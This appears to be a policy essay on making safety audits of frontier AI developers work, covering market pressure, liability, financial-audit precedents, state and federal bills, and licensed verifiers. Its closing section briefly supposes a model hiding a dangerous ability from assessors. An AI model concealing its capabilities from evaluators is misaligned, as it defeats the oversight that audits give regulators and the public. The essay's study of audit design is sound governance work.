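Large customers could make a safety audit a condition of their contracts with AI developers, and demand the right to cancel if the developer loses its certificate or hides an incident. Many already refuse to buy software from a supplier without a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines controls over matters such as data security. Raji and colleagues call an audit on behalf of a contract partner a *second-party* audit, and one by an independent outsider a *third-party* audit.

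A bank that buys an AI system will mostly ask about losses it could suffer itself, for example if the system leaked the bank's data. It has less reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon. A developer can also satisfy a customer without making the system any safer. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI suppliers have kept up sales by promising to cover customers' losses without limit.

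Customers can also be misled about what an audit found. The facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed to be "100% accurate" by a method the American Civil Liberties Union had used. Raji and colleagues point out that the claim did not address the legal and ethical problems with how the company had collected people's photographs. A customer should therefore ask for the full report.

Governments are large customers with a duty to the public, so they have more reason than other customers to demand protection for bystanders. A health ministry could refuse to buy any model whose developer had not let an outsider test its safeguards against biological misuse. This condition would help everyone if the developer used the same safeguards for all its customers.

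A government's influence as a customer depends on how much the developer wants the contract. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered American federal agencies a year's use of their products for $1. The companies clearly valued the business for reasons other than immediate income, so the threat of losing it might still influence them. But a government department can also fail to protect the public. An army may want a model with fewer restrictions, and an agency that already depends on one developer may find it hard to leave.

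### What investors can do

Investors can act faster than most customers because they can sell their shares or refuse to provide more money. Investors in a private company can ask for a safety audit before they invest. But some of the largest investors also profit from selling the developers' products. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, and all three sell access to AI models through their cloud services.

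A stock market listing gives many more people a reason to read an audit, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both been preparing for one. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was considering a listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion, and the Financial Times reported in December that Anthropic had hired lawyers to prepare for its own. Much of this preparation happens in private, because an American company can send the SEC a draft of its *prospectus*, the document that describes the company to investors, without publishing it. The company must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors.

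The prospectus must include audited accounts and the main risks to the business. After listing, the company must publish quarterly and annual reports and announce certain events quickly. For example, it must disclose a cyberattack within four working days of deciding that the attack is material. If it claims that outsiders have confirmed its models are safe, and the claim is false, investors may be able to sue.

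These rules protect investors, so a danger to the public matters only if it could affect the value of the shares. If a company worth $1 trillion has to pay $500 million after an accident, it loses 0.05 per cent of its value, which many investors could reasonably ignore. Companies also tend to describe risks in general terms. A warning that "our models may cause harm" protects the company from the complaint that it hid the danger, but investors learn almost nothing from it about how large the danger is.

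A listing could also make assessors more careful, because investors can sue them for material errors in a report they let the company include in its prospectus. But that risk might encourage the defensive auditing that Arruñada describes. A small non-profit assessor might refuse to let the company use its report, since one lost lawsuit could bankrupt it.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both *public benefit corporations*, so their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. They can therefore act on a bad safety report even if doing so lowers profits. But under the law of Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike that balance, so someone whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted cyberattack could not bring such a suit.

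### Losses larger than the company

Tomei and colleagues argue that better information would let markets reward safer AI. They describe the value of an investment with the formula

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X).

RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of the return, and λ is how strongly the investor dislikes uncertainty. An audit that reveals a serious danger could lower E(X) or raise σ(X), making the developer less attractive to investors. This pressure should work for faults that drive away customers or lead to affordable fines. But the formula uses the investor's own returns. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out harm to others unless somebody adds it, and they do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

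Shareholders can lose everything they put into a company, but normally no more. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $500 million. A safeguard that removed the danger for $1 billion a year would be well worth it for the public but not for shareholders, even if everyone knew the exact risk from an audit. Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*, because a court cannot collect more than the company has.

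Shareholders who dislike uncertainty might still pay for the safeguard. If the company's value is otherwise certain, the danger gives it a standard deviation of about $15.8 billion, so the safeguard is worth its price to them once λ exceeds about 0.03. But investors who own shares in hundreds of companies have less reason to pay for protection against a risk at one of them.

Whether a company can pay for a disaster it causes depends partly on its size. The 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico cost BP about $65 billion, and the company was large enough to pay it. TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant, was worth roughly 3.4 trillion yen before the 2011 disaster. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the disaster's total cost at 21.5 trillion yen, more than six times as much. The state took control of TEPCO in 2012, and taxpayers and electricity customers have had to help pay.

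Some investors do have a reason to care about larger losses. A pension fund that owns shares in almost every big company would suffer if an AI disaster damaged the rest of the economy. It could therefore want a developer to spend more on safety than the developer's other shareholders would choose. Selling its shares in the developer would not protect its other investments, so it would have to use its votes. But it might own only 1 per cent of the developer, and founders sometimes keep shares with extra votes. It would also have no financial reason to count deaths or injuries that did not affect the value of its investments.

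## Making audits compulsory and supervising the auditors

Customers, insurers and investors mainly protect themselves, so protecting bystanders probably requires a law that makes developers accept an audit. Financial audit laws require companies to hire an auditor, and they also determine who may do the work, what else the auditor may sell to the client, who can sue over a bad audit, and who inspects the auditor.

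### What the law adds to a financial audit

An American listed company must have a yearly audit from an accounting firm registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The firm's auditors may not own shares in the client, and the partner in charge must hand over to a colleague after five years. A committee of outside directors hires the firm, so managers cannot easily replace an auditor who asks awkward questions.

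The law can also give auditors a right to evidence. In Britain an auditor can demand information from any of the client's employees, and an employee who knowingly misleads the auditor commits a crime. Apollo has no such right at OpenAI.

People who lose money because of a careless audit can sometimes sue the auditor. In 2019 PwC, one of the four biggest accounting firms, agreed to pay $335 million to settle a case over its audits of Colonial Bank, which had failed ten years earlier after a large fraud.

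Until 2002, American accounting firms mostly reviewed each other's work. A month after Enron went bankrupt, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that a review by its rival Deloitte had found its quality controls sound. Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB to inspect the firms instead. The board gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies, so it doesn't depend on the auditors it inspects.

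### What the inspectors find

PCAOB inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the files and check whether the evidence supports the opinion. Every year they visit firms with more than 100 listed clients, and they visit smaller firms at least every three years.

| Year of inspection | Inspected audits without enough evidence, all firms | The four biggest firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
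| 2024 | 39% | 20% |

An auditor can approve correct accounts without doing enough work, so these figures don't mean that 39 per cent of companies published false accounts. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors look for audits that are likely to have problems. Still, one in five inspected audits by the biggest firms fell short after two decades of inspections. New AI assessors could well do worse, and nobody would know unless someone read their files.

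Inspections work only if the auditor doesn't know which files the inspectors will choose. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, one of the big four audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and some of them improved the files. KPMG paid a $50 million fine in 2019.

The PCAOB also depends on politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the plan. The SEC, which appoints the board, pushed out the board's chair that July and appointed a new chair and three other new members in January 2026. It also cut the board's 2026 budget by about 9 per cent. An inspector of AI auditors would face at least as much pressure, because its decisions could delay a product that the government wants.

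### What the AI laws require

No AI law in force has all the features of the law on financial audits.

| Instrument | Must developers have an audit? | Who may do it? | Who checks the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law on financial audits | Yes, every year if listed | Registered accounting firms | The PCAOB |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | An independent third party | No licensing body |
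| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Registered auditors, some with an optional IVO credential | The Government Operations Agency |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside tests of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | No regular inspector |
| FRONTIER Act (a federal bill) | Yes, every year for large developers, plus a report every six months for the largest | Competent third parties for the yearly audit, licensed IVOs for the reports | The Commerce Department, for IVOs only |
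| White House Accord | Only as a voluntary promise | An external auditor | Nobody with legal powers |

Illinois will require audits but will not license the auditors. California will register auditors, but audits there will be voluntary. The Illinois law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. OpenAI and Anthropic took part in negotiating the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Their involvement makes the law easier for them to accept, but it also means they helped write the rules for their own audits.

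California has the most detailed rules on independence. From 2029, anyone selling audits of whether an AI system's controls comply with state law must register first, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Auditors may not have interests that could reasonably impair their objectivity, and they may not evaluate their own earlier work. Anyone who was responsible at the developer for the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. Auditors must also keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years, so an inspector could check an old opinion after an accident.

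An auditor who wants a higher credential can apply to become an independent verification organisation (IVO). The California State Assembly considered an earlier version of SB 813 that would have created a commission to write one set of standards for meeting legal requirements and another for exceeding them. The final law leaves the details to the Government Operations Agency. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and to finish key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

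New York's RAISE Act requires developers to disclose their safety practices and report incidents, and it creates an office to oversee them. The office could use an auditor's findings, but the act does not require developers to obtain any.

In Europe, developers that sign the Code of Practice agree to have outsiders test models with *systemic risk*, the AI Act's term for dangers large enough to affect society as a whole. A developer can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer that offered poor terms might also fail to find anyone. Even then, the AI Act lets the AI Office test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

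The White House Accord of September 2026 is the weakest of these instruments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no court can make them keep the promise. A company that falsely told customers it was keeping the promise might still break the law against deceiving consumers.

### California's plan for compulsory audits

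Newsom's order also asked for advice on stronger laws. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would set minimum safety standards, and licensed IVOs would turn them into tests. The IVOs would assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could order a developer to shut down a model at once if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

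CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says that the state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or expertise. The report also asks legislators to consider letting the state assign auditors to developers. Rif Saurous of METR had told California senators in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

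The report also suggests a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors, to help fund CalCompute, a public computing service. This would work against the report's other ideas by making thorough audits more expensive. With a 20 per cent surcharge, an extra $1 million of testing would cost a developer $1.2 million. A charge on the developer's revenue could raise the same money without adding to the price of testing.

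The report has no legal force. Newsom had vetoed a bill with some of the same measures two years earlier, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but his statement in CalMatters does not mention compulsory audits.

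### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to the law on financial audits. It would require a yearly audit, against the developer's own framework, of companies that have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The developer and the auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would have a right of access to the records, staff and systems needed for the work, though the developer could insist on keeping the material on its premises.

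The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the report first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any faults, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the proposed fixes were enough. If the IVO decided that an earlier finding no longer held, for example because the model had changed, it would have to report this within a week.

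The Commerce Department could read the IVO's files or order a fresh assessment to check its findings. This power resembles the back-checks that made pollution auditors more honest in Gujarat. The PCAOB has to inspect firms regularly, but the department could choose never to use its power. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the official in charge, who would therefore probably be less independent than the PCAOB.

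The bill's definition of acceptable risk is weak because a developer meets it whenever a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $200 billion a year and has a 1 per cent annual chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion a year, so the model passes. A $1 billion safeguard that cut the chance to 0.1 per cent would prevent $90 billion of expected damage a year, but the IVO could not fail the developer for leaving it out. The benefits may also go mostly to the developer and its customers while other people bear the risk. A better rule would also require any safeguard that costs much less than the expected damage it would prevent.

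A developer that denied an IVO access could be fined up to $1 million a day, which is less than 1 per cent of daily revenue for a company that makes $50 billion a year. The threat of an emergency order would matter more, because the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and breaking the order could cost $10 million a day and send an executive to prison.

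Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. In November Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, proposed letting officials order such corrections, according to Broadband Breakfast. Her changes would also expand independent verification.

Trahan's revision of the bill would also let states keep stricter rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original would have stopped states from imposing new auditing, disclosure and incident-reporting duties on developers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said it would put the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Under the revision, California could go ahead with state-assigned auditors even if Congress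 let developers choose their own.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December the Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. A stronger bill has better prospects in 2027 because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but President Trump opposes tight regulation and could veto it. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes a panel at which a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate both doubted that a federal law would pass within a year.

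### Should private verifiers compete?

The idea behind IVOs owes much to Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they proposed that governments decide what results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company, including Anthropic, would have to buy the services of one of these regulators but could choose which.

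They argue that governments write rules slowly and struggle to hire experts, while AI methods change every few months. A private regulator that invents a faster or more accurate test can win clients with it. Suppose the government requires that a misuse filter miss fewer than one dangerous request in 1,000. One regulator might send millions of automated requests, while another might look inside the model for signs that it detects the user's intent. The government doesn't have to know in advance which method is better, as long as it can measure how many dangerous requests get through.

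Competition could also reward leniency. To counter this, Hadfield and Clark would have the government monitor results and revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients did badly. Fathom similarly wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes. A verifier that lost its licence would lose every client at once, which should make it less willing to please any one of them.

Scholl doubts that this threat would work, since governments are often lenient with failed auditors. The accounting firm that audited the cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a $745,000 fine over that work, roughly 0.01 per cent of the $8 billion or so in customers' money that was missing when FTX collapsed in 2022. He also points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left.

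Customers might not want strict verifiers either. Scholl argues that some AI buyers would prefer a verifier that asks for as little as possible, since they don't bear all the risks and lighter checks leave more time for new features. People who buy a building, by contrast, usually want it to meet a demanding fire code because they could die in a fire.

The threat is especially weak for rare disasters. Suppose a strict verifier would keep each client's chance of causing a disaster at 0.1 per cent a year, and a lenient one would let it rise to 0.5 per cent. A lenient verifier with two clients would still have about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a disaster. Meanwhile, it could take clients from the strict verifier by offering quicker and cheaper checks.

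The FRONTIER Act allows the government to revoke a verifier's licence before anything goes wrong if it sees that the verifier's tests are poor. But the government would then need experts who could repeat the tests, and private verifiers were supposed to solve the shortage of such experts. It is also hard, even for experts, to design evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

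Verifiers could also protect themselves by being too cautious. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO whose client's safeguards prove inadequate can keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. An IVO therefore has a reason to list every weakness it can think of. A report with 300 recommendations would protect the IVO, but the developer might overlook the most important ones. This would be another form of the defensive auditing that Arruñada describes.

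Freedman, who runs Fathom, also argues that independent verifiers could keep the facts separate from the political decisions about them. Scholl replies that vaccines are safe, but the evidence for this has not kept them out of politics. He is right that verifiers can't end political arguments, but they could still help a legislator find out whether a developer had run a test.

Competition among verifiers is most useful where failures happen often enough to be counted, as with misuse filters, and least useful for preventing a disaster that may never have happened before. Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on California's November report, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The report suggested that the state might choose the auditors, which would remove much of the pressure on them to be lenient. The state could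 still reward good tests by giving more work to the verifiers that had found the most serious faults.

### Who can sue after a passed audit

Some proposals would reward developers for passing an audit. An early version of SB 813 gave a certified developer a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by its model, and Fathom's proposal includes a similar protection. The final law gives weaker protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that the company was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, in the words that Mondaq quotes. According to Mondaq, courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favour, but the exact meaning is unclear. An audit might also count against a company that ignored a safeguard the auditor had recommended.

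Even partial protection from liability can change what a developer spends on safety. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing a $1 billion lawsuit, an expected cost of $10 million. A $4 million safeguard that halves the risk saves $5 million, so the developer buys it. If passing an audit halves the chance that a court will hold the developer responsible, the safeguard saves only $2.5 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer buys it only if the verifier insists.

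The best argument for protecting developers from lawsuits is that they need a reason to volunteer for an audit. That argument no longer applies once audits are compulsory, and the FRONTIER Act gives developers no such protection.

It does protect the IVOs, however. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries that resulted from the IVO's wilful misconduct. Even then, the victims would need clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO carelessly missed a flaw that led to a $5 billion theft, the victims could not recover any of their losses from the IVO.

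Without some protection from liability, there might be no IVOs. A non-profit with a budget of $20 million cannot promise to pay for a disaster, and an insurer might refuse to cover it. But the bill goes further than it needs to. Germany limits how much an auditor must pay for ordinary negligence, and after Wirecard it raised the limit for audits of listed companies from €4 million to €16 million. A similar limit for IVOs would give them a reason to be careful without bankrupting them over one mistake.

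### The case for public testers

Governments could also do some of the testing themselves. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies: Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations and Audits?*, compared auditing in nine industries to work out when this makes sense. They point to three conditions that favour a public body:

1. The possible harm is very large.
2. The auditor needs highly sensitive information.
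3. It is expensive to verify what the company says.

All three apply to the most dangerous AI models. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors could handle governance, computer security and black-box tests, because other industries already have experience with such work. A public body would supervise them.

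To test whether a model reveals something useful to someone building a nuclear weapon, for example, the tester has to know which answers are correct and secret. An ordinary private company has no right to that information. In 2025 Anthropic worked with the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons to build a filter for dangerous questions about them.

The nuclear industry also has embedded public inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every operating power plant and recovers most of its budget through fees from the companies it regulates. A plant's owner can't cancel the inspectors' contract or refuse to let them back in.

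The usual objection is that governments can't pay enough to hire experienced researchers. Most American civil service salaries are capped a little below $200,000, far less than such a researcher can earn at a frontier developer. Stein and colleagues think a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of people for this work.

Congress set up the PCAOB as a non-profit corporation outside the civil service, so it can pay salaries closer to those of accounting firms. Its chair earned more than $670,000 a year until the SEC cut the salary by about half for 2026. Good pay may not be essential for recruiting experts, though. Britain's AI Security Institute has hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of whom presumably accepted less money because they wanted to do public work.

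Political pressure is harder to avoid, because a president who wants faster AI development could appoint lenient testers or close the agency. Private assessors and state governments would then be a useful backup. It would be sensible for public testers to do the secret and most dangerous work, while several private organisations examine the rest and are free to publish their own conclusions.

### Too few auditors and too few clients

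Both competition and rotation need enough organisations to choose from. About 1,500 accounting firms are registered with the PCAOB, yet four of them audit nearly all the largest American companies. In 2005 KPMG, one of the four, admitted helping clients evade taxes and agreed to pay $456 million, but prosecutors did not put the firm on trial. Many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of leaving only three large firms.

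AI has far fewer assessors. If three licensed IVOs each had two of six large developers as clients, losing one client would halve an IVO's business, so it would have a strong reason to please both. If the government revoked one IVO's licence, the other two would have to take on its clients, increasing their workload by half. Officials might therefore keep a poorly performing IVO in business, as Scholl fears.

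The audits themselves would need many more people. Apollo's project at OpenAI uses six people for four months to examine four claims. Two such projects a year would occupy four people full-time. If a complete assessment took five times as much work, it would need 20 full-time specialists per developer, or 120 for six developers. Inspecting their work would require additional staff.

Many of the people who could audit frontier AI developers already work for them. Others move between developers and outside organizations. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, argues that the state must strengthen its system for evaluating AI. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state's emergency services office, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. California's 12-month rule for former employees makes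 sense, but it will make qualified auditors even harder to find at first.

The FRONTIER Act seems designed for a shortage of IVOs. The largest developers would not need an IVO until a year after the government had licensed one that had room for a client. Congress's auditors would report each year on how many IVOs existed, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were. An IVO could also hire specialists for part of an assessment, so a biology group might contribute without having to assess a whole company.

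Licensing more types of organisation would also help. Virginia is studying how to license AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition. California will treat licensed accounting firms as meeting some of its independence and reporting requirements, and will let independent verification organisations reuse audits under standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 where the requirements overlap. These measures should make it easier to find people who can check access controls and approval records, but they won't produce many who can tell whether a model is hiding a dangerous ability.

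Until there are more assessors, developers could keep the same assessment organisation for several years but have different people lead the work, as American accounting firms do by rotating their lead partners. For a similar reason, nuclear inspectors stay at one plant for at most seven years. A second organisation could repeat a small part of each assessment. This would need far fewer specialists than replacing the whole team every year, and the new people would not have to learn everything about the developer at once.
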